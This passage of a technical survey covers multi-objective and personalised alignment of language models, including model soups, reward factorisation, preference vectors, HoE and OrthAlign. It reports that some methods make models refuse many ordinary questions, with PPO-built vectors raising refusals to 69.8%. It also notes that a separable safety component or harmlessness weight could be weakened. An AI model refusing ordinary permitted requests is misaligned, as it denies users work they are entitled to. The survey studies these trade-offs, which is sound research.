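Here $p_j$ is the current data mixture for specialist $j$, and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is that specialist's share in the merged model chosen for objective $k$. This relies on the approximation that, for small amounts of fine-tuning, merging specialists in certain proportions has about the same effect as training on data mixed in those proportions. Developers can therefore test a mixture without training on it. Returning to one shared model after each round also stops the specialists from drifting too far apart.

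When the objectives were mathematics, code and instruction-following, the method had the highest average score on both Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo-7B, beating plain averaging, TIES and a single model trained on the best mixture found by merging. The gains were largest for instruction-following. On MATH-500, the Qwen model scored 82.4%, slightly less than with plain averaging.

The mixtures and merging proportions also transferred to a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, without another search. The average score was 37.53, compared with 34.14 for merging pure specialists equally and 33.37 for training on equal amounts of all the data. The gains again came from code and instruction-following, while the mathematics score was 32.0%, down from 37.0% with equal merging.

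For Qwen, the iterative method required 70% as much training as one full round of training the specialists, and for OLMo it required 75%. It needs less because the rounds are short and each builds on the last. A simpler version, which trains pure specialists to find the mixtures and then starts again, required twice as much training as one full round.

These figures cover training only. Kim and colleagues generated four answers to each of about 3,000 benchmark questions, so a full test of one model takes about 12,000 answers. Testing many merged models could use up much of the saving. Kim and colleagues also don't describe keeping separate questions for the final test, so the search may have favoured models that suited these benchmarks.

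The method also loses some modularity. After the first round, each specialist depends on the others' data and on a shared model built from all of them, so a developer who wants to replace the code data has to repeat most of the process. The experiments covered skills and answering styles learned from examples, so it isn't clear how well the method would handle conflicting rewards in reinforcement learning.

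### Searching for the merging coefficients

Testing every combination of coefficients soon becomes impractical. Kim and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next model to test based on the results so far. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (Agarwal, Bonagiri et al., 2026) studies the same kind of search in more detail.

The search starts with a few merged models. For each objective, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at untested coefficients and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks the coefficients with the largest expected increase in hypervolume, tests the resulting merged model and updates the predictions. This favours coefficients with high predicted scores or uncertain predictions.

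Agarwal and colleagues merged Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B models that specialised in instruction-following, mathematics and, in some tests, code. They used 30% of the benchmark questions for the search and the other 70% for the final comparison. Bayesian search beat random search in 11 of 12 comparisons, though it tested 4 to 18 more models per run.

The advantage of Bayesian search over random search depended on the number of coefficients to choose. With two Qwen specialists and a single coefficient, random search was marginally better, with a hypervolume of 0.0664 against 0.0659. Bayesian search was much better when Agarwal and colleagues divided the layers into four blocks and gave each block its own proportions. For three Llama specialists merged in this way, it reached 0.0634, compared with 0.0289 for random search.

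The soup failed in the quadratic example because both parameters had to use the same proportions. Giving each block its own proportions also relaxes that restriction. With Bayesian search, separate proportions beat plain averaging in all four of Agarwal and colleagues' settings, without further training of the specialists.

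## Personalised soups: combining traits for each user

In rewarded soups, developers can merge specialists for any weighting, but someone still has to choose the weighting. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lets the user choose, because its objectives are traits that people disagree about, such as whether an answer should be short or thorough. The method trains one specialist for each trait and merges the ones a user asks for.

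The six traits come in three pairs:

| Dimension | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school pupil could follow it | Only a PhD student in the field could follow it |
| Length | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with all the background |
| Style | Friendly, witty and humorous | Unfriendly |

A user picks one option from each row, which gives eight combinations. Jang and colleagues describe the preferences as conflicting. The sharpest conflicts are between the two options in a row, and no user gets both, so the merged model only has to handle milder conflicts, such as being funny while writing for specialists.

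### Training the specialists

The starting point is Tulu-7B, an open model that already follows instructions. Jang and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from its training data and went through four steps:

1. For each trait, a larger model, Tulu-30B, writes two answers to a prompt while following an instruction to show that trait. GPT-4, standing in for a human annotator, picks the answer that shows it better.
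2. A reward model for the trait learns from these choices. It also learns to score an answer with the trait above a neutral one, and a neutral one above a negative one. Without these easier comparisons, the reinforcement learning was less robust.
3. PPO trains a LoRA adapter on each reward, which produces six specialists.
4. When a user picks three traits, the system averages the parameters of the three matching specialists.

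If the three specialists have equal shares, the merged model is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{3}(\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3)$$

where $\theta_0$ is Tulu-7B and $\delta_i$ is the change that training made to specialist $i$. Each trait therefore keeps only a third of its change. This works for the same reason as in rewarded soups: the specialists share a starting point and stay close to it.

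The main competing method, Prompted-MORL, trains a model conditioned on a prompt that names all three traits. A reward model scores each answer on each trait, and PPO maximises the average of the three scores. Training covers all eight combinations of traits. For this method, a single reward model that takes the trait as an instruction worked better than several separate ones. Jang and colleagues suspect that separate reward models score on different scales, which makes their rewards hard to average.

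### Two judges and two winners

The test used 50 open-ended prompts and all eight trait combinations. For each pair of answers, the judge decided which better showed each of the three traits, and the answer that won on more traits won the comparison. GPT-4 judged every prompt. Jang and colleagues also hired 24 crowdworkers, and the published counts of their judgements add up to 30 comparisons per combination. The table shows each method's average win rate against the other five, excluding ties.

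| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B, unchanged | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Traits in the prompt, no extra training | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on all six traits | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Personalised soup | 55.2% | 55.3% |

The soup ranked first when GPT-4 was the judge and second when people were. In direct comparisons between the two leading methods, the soup had 174 wins and 154 losses with GPT-4 judging, and 67 wins, 86 losses and 87 ties with people judging. The two methods could easily be equally good, because even if every comparison were independent, the 95% interval for the soup's win rate would run from about 48% to 58% with GPT-4 and from 36% to 52% with people.

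Another problem with the human averages is that they don't match the paper's detailed counts. Recalculating from the counts gives 57.5% for supervised fine-tuning, 57.2% for Prompted-MORL and 54.2% for the soup. Jang and colleagues emphasise that the soup beat a model given supervised fine-tuning on all the traits at once, which earlier work on merging had treated as an upper limit. The soup won that direct comparison by 78 to 65, but it comes third on the recalculated averages.

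Jang and colleagues also used the 50 test prompts to decide which version of each trained model to keep. This could make the trained models look somewhat better than they would on new prompts.

In a separate test, GPT-4 judged which answer was better overall, without considering any particular trait. Ordinary RLHF did best. The soup, Prompted-MORL and supervised fine-tuning all performed about as well as the unchanged Tulu-7B, while putting the traits in the prompt without training did much worse. So there is a trade-off between tailoring answers to one user and scoring well on general preference. This is unsurprising, since half the trait combinations ask for an unfriendly answer. None of these tests measured knowledge, reasoning or calibration, so they don't show how large the alignment tax was.

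### Adding traits and the cost of combinations

Jang and colleagues then added two styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations to sixteen. They trained two more specialists for the soup and retrained Prompted-MORL on all sixteen combinations. With GPT-4 as the only judge, the soup won 59.06% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

The published samples suggest that quality was uneven. When asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, the elementary, concise and sassy model answered that it was neither, adding, "It is a plant! Duh!" The elementary, informative and sassy model's answer included the claim that the ancient Greeks and Romans sent love letters in bananas. The expert, informative and sassy model gave a long account of chromosomes and fungal disease with no sass. Several answers contain invented words such as "herbstalk". The paper doesn't include Prompted-MORL's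 answers to the same question, so it isn't clear how much of the unevenness comes from merging and how much from using a small model.

The main argument for the soup is that it takes less compute to train. Jang and colleagues say its training compute grows linearly with the number of preferences, while that of Prompted-MORL grows exponentially. With $d$ dimensions and two options in each, the soup needs $2d$ specialists to serve $2^d$ combinations. Three dimensions need 6 specialists for 8 combinations, and ten dimensions need 20 specialists for 1,024 combinations.

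The number of combinations does grow exponentially, but the compute needed for joint training may not. Prompted-MORL is one model, and its training compute would grow that fast only if it needed a fixed amount of training on every combination. Practice at being concise for a child probably helps it to be concise for a specialist too, so developers might train on a sample of the combinations and rely on the model to generalise. Jang and colleagues didn't hold out any combinations from training to test this. In Lee, Cho and Park's comparison, one conditioned model covered two objectives in about half the GPU time that two soup specialists needed.

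The soup has a clearer advantage when the list of traits changes, because Prompted-MORL then needs more training and could get worse at what it already does. With either method, a developer who wants to check all 1,024 combinations has to run 1,024 tests.

The experiment also provides little evidence about larger numbers of dimensions. The increase from eight combinations to sixteen came from adding options to the style dimension, so each user's model still merged only three specialists. With ten dimensions and equal shares, each trait would keep only a tenth of its change, and most traits might be too faint to notice in the merged model.

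### Learning a weighting from a user's choices

Personalised soups depend on a fixed list of traits and on users who can say which ones they want. Two methods from 2025 drop both requirements. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, present PReF, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, present a close relative. Both assume that everyone's preferences are different mixtures of the same few components:

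$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward function of user $u$, the $\phi_k$ are reward components that all users share, and the $w_{u,k}$ are that user's weights. Recommender systems use the same idea to predict which films someone will like from a few ratings. The method first learns the components and weights together from many users' comparisons. For a new user, it keeps the components fixed and estimates only the weights, which takes far less data than training a separate reward model.

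Suppose the reward has two components, brevity and warmth, and answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B on brevity but 1 point lower on warmth. A user who weights brevity at 0.8 and warmth at 0.2 has a reward gap of 1.4 and, under the Bradley–Terry model, prefers A 80% of the time. A user with the weights reversed has a gap of −0.4 and prefers A 40% of the time. A single vote for A is twice as likely to come from the first user, and several such votes are enough to tell the two users apart.

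Because some questions reveal more about a user than others, PReF tracks the uncertainty about each mixture of weights and generates a pair of answers that differ most where the uncertainty is greatest. With this selection, 15 judgements were as informative as more than 40 on random pairs. Using more than about six components brought little improvement. On simulated users, PReF's answers beat the original model's 77% of the time after 5 judgements, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20.

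Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a version tailored to those weights. Volunteers chose the tailored version 67% of the time (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This is encouraging for such a short questionnaire, particularly as the components came from simulated users. But the volunteers never compared answers tailored to them with answers tailored to somebody else, so part of the gain could come from changes that most people would like.

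Fitted weights may also work better than written instructions. In the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers and wrote down how they wanted a chatbot to behave. With language models as judges, answers that followed those instructions beat the default 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after 5 judgements and 80.2% after 10. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Hannah Rose Kirk and others in which users also preferred models fine-tuned on preference data to models given information about the user in the prompt.

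It is less certain how well these methods predict real people's choices. Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a single reward model for everyone. A year later, Lee, Kweon and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different base model and added their own method, VRF (*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, 2026). The table shows how often each reward model correctly predicted new users' choices, where guessing would score 50%.

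| Data | Judgements per new user (LoRe paper) | Shared model (LoRe paper) | LoRe (LoRe paper) | Shared model (VRF paper) | LoRe (VRF paper) | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| Reddit summaries, real annotators | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| PRISM, real users | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

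The large gains on simulated users are weak evidence that the method works for real people. PersonalLLM creates each user as a weighted mixture of ten reward models, which is the formula the method assumes, and real people may not follow it. On Reddit summaries, personalising added about 0.5 to 2.5 points.

The two papers' results differ most on PRISM. LoRe scored ten points above the shared model in its original test but half a point below it in the rerun. Bose and colleagues trained a small layer on top of a large, frozen reward model, while the rerun fine-tuned all of a much smaller model. Even with different setups, a ten-point gain from about four judgements is surprising, since four choices between two answers can distinguish at most sixteen kinds of user. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports about 63% on PRISM for ordinary shared reward models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so a larger shared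 model doesn't explain the 71%. A gain of one or two points looks like the safer estimate for real users with so little data.

VRF is designed to make better use of sparse data by estimating a range of plausible preferences for each user instead of a single point. The range is wide for a user with three judgements and narrow for one with nineteen consistent judgements, and training gives less weight to the uncertain cases. VRF fits a new user in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for LoRe, PReF and a similar method. Even the slower methods take only about a tenth of a second, so the time users spend giving judgements matters far more than the computing time.

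These methods produce a reward function for each user, which then has to steer the language model's output. PReF applies the function while the model generates text, or uses it to choose the best of several answers. Bose and colleagues suggest training one language model for each component and combining the models using the user's weights, as a soup does, but their experiments cover only the reward model.

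Such a soup would be less modular than the one Jang and colleagues built. The components are learned together, and many sets fit the same data equally well, so a component need not match a trait that people would recognise. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label each component after training by looking at the answers that scored highest and lowest on it. Some labels were clear, such as "Informal vs. Formal". But a developer can't swap one component for a better version as easily as they could replace a specialist in humour, and a user may not understand what a given weight controls.

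### How far users should set their own weights

Much of the argument for letting users choose a model's traits concerns who chooses them now. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) complain of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which fewer than a hundred people typically supply the judgements that shape a model for everyone. For example, about 20 workers provided 80% of the comparisons used by Bai and colleagues. On this view, models are already personalised to a small, unrepresentative group. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of PRISM, adds that a single aligned model rests on an "illusion of consensus". Nearly everyone asks for truthfulness, but people differ on what makes an answer true, and they disagree openly about guardrails and how human a chatbot should seem.

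Most people in this debate want some limits on what users can control. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, propose three tiers, in which lower tiers cannot override higher ones. The law comes first and rules out content such as incitement to genocide. Each provider then sets its own limits, so one company might allow "anti-woke" jokes or far-left politics and another might not. Users decide the rest. Reading level and style, for example, could be left entirely to them because these settings make a model more useful and create few risks for others.

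By that standard, all six of the original traits in personalised soups are safe to hand over. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) similarly treats tone, length and format as low-stakes preferences, but calls for stronger consent and a right to deletion when a system uses health information, emotional states or guesses about politics and religion. Learned weights are harder to classify. An unlabelled component could correlate closely with political opinion, which a user who only compared pairs of answers would never have agreed to reveal.

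Another objection is that users' choices may not be good for them. Kirk and colleagues warn that personalised models could reinforce existing biases and encourage dependence, and they don't assume that users would endorse the results on reflection. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the concern that a model fitted to someone's present values could keep that person from the experiences that change people. It suggests quickly updating the system's information about the user. Those updates would help only if the user's choices still showed that their values had changed, which is less likely if every answer already reflects the old values.

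*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) warns that a model that can express an idea in terms of a user's values can also use those values to persuade them. It concludes that no change to the method can separate these two abilities, and recommends telling users when a system has tailored an answer to their values. It also found that its models adapted more readily to people who prioritise caring for others than to those who prioritise their own success.

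There is still little evidence about how personalisation affects people over time. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some used an ordinary chatbot, and others used one that remembered earlier conversations or had information from a survey. How close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not it was personalised. Personalisation did affect how they shared information and felt about seeking advice. Five days is too short to reveal the slower effects that critics fear, and the trial personalised the chatbot through its prompt rather than through rewards or model merging.

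Harmlessness is the most difficult weight to hand over to users. MODPO and rewarded soups both treat it like any other weight, so a user with full control could set it to zero. The tiers proposed by Kirk and colleagues would require the provider to limit that choice. In a soup, the limit has to account for the fact that the coefficients sum to one, so adding traits can reduce the weight on harmlessness. If a harmlessness specialist has an equal share with the others, its share falls from a half to a quarter as the user goes from one trait to three, without anyone deciding to make the model less safe. A provider could reserve a fixed share for it, but would still have to test the combinations because a merged model's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the coefficients. A minimum level of harmlessness, like the constraint in MOPO, fits the tiers better than a minimum weight. Jang and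 colleagues included no harmlessness specialist and ran no safety tests, so their results don't show whether a soup of user-chosen traits would stay within such a limit.

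## Preference vectors and adapters: adding and routing components

Averaging specialist models gives each objective a smaller share as developers add more objectives. Developers can instead calculate how training changed each specialist and add those changes to the original model at any strength. Preference Vector adds the changes directly. HoE compresses them into adapters and selects among the adapters as the model generates text. OrthAlign restricts each change during training so that it interferes less with earlier objectives.

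### Adding, scaling and subtracting weight changes

A weight change is the difference between a model's parameters after and before training:

$$\delta = \theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}$$

A toy model has three parameters, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs $ab + c$ for some input. Two training runs start from the same parameters, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

| Model | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Output |
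|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.50 |
| After helpfulness training | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 3.10 |
| After harmlessness training | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 3.20 |
| Both changes added | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 3.92 |
| Both changes added at half strength | 1.2 | 2.15 | 0.6 | 3.18 |
| Helpfulness change subtracted | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.90 |

The helpfulness change is (0.4, 0, −0.2) and the harmlessness change is (0, 0.3, 0.4). Adding both keeps the full change to $a$ and $b$. The two runs moved $c$ in opposite directions, so their changes partly cancel and $c$ ends up 0.2 above its starting value, which is the wrong direction for helpfulness. Adding both at half strength gives the same model as averaging the two specialists equally.

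The effects on the output add up only approximately. Separately, the changes raise it by 0.6 and 0.7, but together they raise it by 1.42 instead of 1.3. The extra 0.12 appears because the model multiplies $a$ by $b$. Doubling both changes makes the discrepancy four times as large. Real networks also multiply parameters together, across many layers, so adding small changes is safer than adding large ones.

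Tangent-space fine-tuning removes this discrepancy by training a straight-line approximation of the network around its starting parameters:

$$f(\theta_0 + \delta) \approx f(\theta_0) + \nabla f(\theta_0)\cdot\delta$$

For the toy model, the approximation is $2.5 + 2\delta_a + \delta_b + \delta_c$, and the two changes together raise it by exactly 1.3. The approximation requires extra compute at each step and may learn less than the full network could. It also doesn't resolve real conflicts, since two changes that push the same output in opposite directions still cancel. Preference Vector, HoE and OrthAlign train ordinary networks, so they have to limit interference in other ways.

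### Preference Vector: training on a preference and its reverse

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train two models for each objective. The first learns from the comparisons as people labelled them. The second learns from the same comparisons with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, so it needs no new data. The preference vector is the difference between the two models:

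$$\phi_{\text{help}} = \theta_{\text{help}+} - \theta_{\text{help}-}$$

Developers then add the vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness to the starting model:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harm}}\,\phi_{\text{harm}}$$

The strengths $\eta$ don't have to sum to one. Liang and colleagues set both to 1 after trying several values on validation data.

In the toy model, suppose that training on the swapped helpfulness labels changes the parameters by (−0.3, 0.3, 0.1). The original change was (0.4, 0, −0.2), so the two aren't exact opposites. Their average, (0.05, 0.15, −0.05), is the effect of training on this data whichever answer it rewards. Subtracting the swapped change from the original removes this shared effect and leaves (0.7, −0.3, −0.3), which depends only on the direction of the preference.

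The main tests used three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues first taught each model to follow instructions, then trained it with DPO on a dataset that labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They compared the result with three joint methods:

- Safe-RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning to maximise helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit.
- BFPO, which combines the two sets of labels in one DPO-style loss.
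- DPO-safe-first, which trains on the helpfulness label when both answers are safe and on the harmlessness label otherwise.

They also tested a rewarded soup made with PPO. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10 and judged how often each model refused to answer when asked 817 ordinary questions.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals | Training time on eight H100s |
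|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% | 31 hours |
| Safe-RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% | 19 hours |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5% | 1 hour |
| DPO-safe-first | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7% | 1 hour |
| Preference Vector | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% | 4 hours |

Preference Vector had the highest helpfulness score on all three models. On harmlessness, it was well ahead of the two joint DPO methods but behind the two methods that used reinforcement learning. Blind rankings by student volunteers gave similar results. Preference Vector won 77.5% of its comparisons on helpfulness, while BFPO, the next best, won 52.3%. On harmlessness, it won 52.2%, behind the soup at 58.6% and Safe-RLHF at 55.0%.

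The method needs four training runs for two objectives, which explains why it took four times as long as the joint DPO methods. It took about an eighth as long as the soup, but most of that saving comes from using DPO instead of PPO. (The paper's appendix gives the total as 4 GPU hours, which doesn't fit with four hours on eight GPUs.)

DPO also seems to account for the low refusal rate. When Liang and colleagues built the vectors from PPO models, the 8B model scored higher on both objectives, as measured by the reward models, but refusals of ordinary questions rose from 10.1% to 69.8%. The PPO vectors were also unstable across three random seeds. The changes from training on the original helpfulness labels had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, and those from the swapped labels 0.87, where 1 means the same direction. The vectors made by subtracting one change from the other had a similarity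 of only 0.26, compared with 0.999 for the corresponding DPO vectors. This suggests that PPO moved both models in much the same direction, whatever the labels, and that subtraction left mostly noise.

### How much does the reversed model add?

Liang and colleagues also tested the method without the reversed models, adding only the changes from training on the original labels. This halves the number of training runs. The scores here come from reward models, and higher is better.

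| Model | Helpfulness, without reversed models | Helpfulness, with | Harmlessness, without | Harmlessness, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.97 | 3.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.45 | 2.00 | 1.27 | 3.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.78 | 1.34 | 1.23 | 2.47 |

The reversed models improved every score, and harmlessness improved by much more than helpfulness. The ablation can't show whether these gains come from a better direction or just from a larger change to the model. The original and reversed changes point in roughly opposite directions, with cosine similarities between −0.47 and −0.71. If they are equally long, the difference between them is 1.7 to 1.85 times as long as either one, so the full method moves the model much further at the same strength. A fairer test would scale up the original change to match, which would take little compute.

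### Changing the strengths and adding objectives

Changing the strengths $\eta$ takes seconds and needs no training. On Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness and harmlessness changed smoothly as the strengths went from −1 to 1. Negative strengths reverse a preference, which can be useful for a trait like wordiness that some users want and others don't. However, anyone who can separate a safety component from a model's other weights can also weaken it.

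The two objectives interfered little in these tests. Their vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.34 to 0.40, so they pointed partly in the same direction. This may be specific to the dataset, and vectors trained on data where the two objectives clashed, like Bai and colleagues', could conflict far more.

Interference did increase with more vectors. Liang and colleagues added one for emotionally supportive counselling and one for honesty to Llama-3.2-3B:

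| Vectors added | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Counselling | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| Those two and counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| Those two and honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

With all four vectors, every score was above the starting model's, which is a good result for components trained separately. However, adding the last two vectors cut the scores on the first two objectives by about a quarter. Adding the counselling vector without the honesty vector also made the model less honest than the starting model. This interference is a trade-off between objectives, although the paper calls it an alignment tax.

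### HoE: extracting adapters from existing models

A full weight change takes as much storage as the model itself. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, compress each change into an adapter. Their method, HoE, starts with existing specialists, such as public models fine-tuned for mathematics or helpfulness, and subtracts the parameters of their shared base model from each.

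The compression uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each piece responds to one pattern in the layer's input, $v_i$, and adds to the layer's output in one direction, $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ sets the size of the effect, and the pieces are ordered from largest singular value to smallest. Keeping the first $r$ pieces gives two thin matrices, the same form as a LoRA adapter.

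In the 2025 version of the paper, Li and colleagues made the adapter for a mathematics specialist by dropping the smallest 40% of the parameter changes, keeping the top 128 components of each matrix, and multiplying the result by 1.9. They chose this factor by looking at test results, which could make the adapter look slightly better than it would on new questions.

HoE also includes adapters for mixtures of objectives. To make one, Li and colleagues merge the full weight changes for a chosen weighting, such as (0.5, 0.5), and then compress the result. They use merging methods that, like TIES, suppress conflicting changes, because simple addition tends to do poorly in the middle of the front. The 2025 version tested each stage on Chinese knowledge, mathematics and code:

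| Model | Chinese (CMMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist in each subject | 38.6 | 70.6 | 17.1 |
| Adapter extracted from that specialist | 37.8 | 66.3 | 16.7 |
| All three changes added | 35.4 | 48.7 | 9.8 |
| All three merged with TIES | 36.4 | 56.2 | 14.0 |
| Compressed adapter for all three | 35.7 | 50.4 | 13.7 |

Extraction lowered scores by at most 4.3 points. Combining the subjects lowered them far more, and the mixed adapter scored about 20 points below the specialist in mathematics.

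### Routing by the weighting

Once the adapters are ready, HoE needs no further training to select and combine them. Each adapter is represented by a weighting, and HoE selects those nearest to the weighting the user requested. Suppose there are adapters at (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and the user requests (0.7, 0.3). The two nearest are (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0). Mixing them in proportions of 60% and 40% gives exactly (0.7, 0.3), so HoE uses those proportions.

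HoE also has small trained routers. A router is a linear layer in each block of the network that reads the model's current internal state and scores the adapters. Each router has its own target weighting, and HoE can select it in the same way as an adapter. The output of a layer is then

$$W_0 x + \sum_j s_j(x)\, B_j A_j x$$

where the shares $s_j(x)$ can change from one layer or token to the next. In a soup they stay fixed for the whole answer. In one example, a user wanted to know what to say to a friend who wore very heavy makeup. The model began its suggestion by relying mainly on the helpfulness adapter, then drew more on harmlessness and humour as it worded the compliment.

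Li and colleagues train the routers with PPO while the adapters stay frozen. They use Tchebycheff scalarisation, which focuses on the worst-performing objective, instead of a weighted sum. In their comparison, weighted sums tended to push training towards the ends of the Pareto front and sometimes made it unstable.

The routers add fairly little, and most of the benefit came from having an adapter near the right trade-off. On a test that balanced harmlessness and humour, three single-objective adapters with one router scored 1.58, and adding more routers raised this only to 1.62. Adding a mixed adapter instead, with no routers, gave 1.70. With that adapter in place, one router raised the score to 1.79 and three raised it to 1.86.

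A router can also pick the wrong component. LoRAMoE, an earlier design that trains its adapters and a single router together, did well on summaries and mathematics in Li and colleagues' tests but had trouble distinguishing harmful requests from similar-looking harmless ones. HoE did better with a router trained specifically for that pair of tasks. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, also identify poorly calibrated routing as a weakness and propose TrinityX, which uses calibrated experts for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. Their AlignX paper, *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, uses the term "axis collapse" for misrouting and catastrophic forgetting together.

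### Tests on 16 objectives and 200 weightings

Li and colleagues tested HoE on 16 objectives and 200 weightings, and compared it with 15 other methods. The objectives included helpfulness, humour, faithfulness, mathematics, code and shorter reasoning. Most tests balanced two or three objectives at once, the largest test of preferences balanced five, and none balanced all 16.

On all seven pairs of objectives, HoE's Pareto front dominated those of rewarded soups and of a method that combines specialists' predictions. It beat the front of RiC, a model that takes the desired rewards in its prompt, on five of the seven. RiC did slightly better at some weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness.

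That pair was also HoE's weak point on two datasets that none of the methods had trained on. With all the weight on helpfulness, HoE scored 3.05 on the first dataset, compared with 1.15 for the starting model and 2.05 for PARM, the next best method. With weight on both helpfulness and harmlessness, HoE scored 1.02 and PARM 1.21. On the second dataset, HoE scored 0.66 for the pair, barely above the starting model's 0.63 and below every other method in the table, including a rewarded soup at 0.74. HoE came first in 11 of the 14 tests on these datasets, but six of the 14 tests involved only one objective, so they measured the quality of a specialist more than the ability to combine specialists.

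The five-objective test used answers scored for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and length. With equal weights, HoE averaged 62.1, RiC 61.1 and the soup 58.2. When the weights on complexity and length rose from 0.2 to 0.33 each, RiC's scores on those two objectives rose by 2.9 and 6.1 points, while HoE's rose by 0.4 and 1.8. RiC lost 8.3 points on correctness, and HoE lost 0.8. HoE had the better average, but a user who wanted longer, more complex answers would have noticed less change with HoE than with RiC.

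### What "no training" leaves out

The HoE paper says that its method removes the need for model training. The abstract in the conference proceedings says "retraining", which is more accurate because somebody has to train the specialists and the routers need reinforcement learning.

For three objectives on Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues report that training HoE took 42 hours for each of three specialists and 3.2 hours for each of two routers, using four A100 GPUs. The total is about 132 hours, of which the routers account for 5%. MODPO took 85 hours to train models for five weightings, RiC took 91 hours, and MORLHF took 210. Li and colleagues' claim that HoE takes significantly less training than MODPO is true only if the specialists are already trained or the developer needs many weightings. MODPO takes 17 hours for each weighting, so HoE takes less total training time once the developer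 needs eight. HoE also takes about 23% longer than a single model to generate text.

Using public specialists avoids most of the training, but a specialist with the right starting point and architecture may not exist for a given objective. The 2025 version acknowledges this and adds that merging and compression may fail in some settings. Developers would also depend on other people's choices of data, which matters a great deal when the objective is harmlessness. In return, they get modularity, since they can add an objective by adding a new adapter and leaving the old ones unchanged.

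### OrthAlign: keeping updates out of each other's way

Preference Vector and HoE combine changes after training, while *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) controls them during training. It trains the model on one objective at a time, usually harmlessness first, and limits each new update to directions that have little effect on the objectives already learned.

In the toy model, the harmlessness change was (0, 0.3, 0.4), and the helpfulness change, (0.4, 0, −0.2), partly undid it. Removing the part that opposed the harmlessness change leaves a helpfulness change of (0.4, 0.096, −0.072), which is perpendicular to the harmlessness change. Sun and colleagues used the same geometry to protect general skills from safety training, and OrthAlign uses it to protect one trained objective from the next.

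In a real network, OrthAlign works on each weight matrix:

1. Train an adapter for the first objective with DPO.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to its weight change. The largest pieces carry most of what the adapter learned.
3. Collect some of the remaining output directions in a matrix $\hat U$.
4. Train on the next objective, replacing each gradient $G$ with $\hat U \hat U^\top G$, so that updates affect the layer's output only in those directions.

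Using more directions gives the new objective more room but puts the old one at greater risk. A direction that hardly mattered at first can become important if training increases its singular value. OrthAlign tests for this in advance by raising the unused singular values to the average of the important ones and measuring how much a reward on the safety data falls. It searches for the largest number of directions that keeps the fall within a set tolerance. As the number of directions rose from 12 to 26, the share of harmless answers fell from 93.8% to 81.3%, while helpfulness changed little beyond 14 directions.

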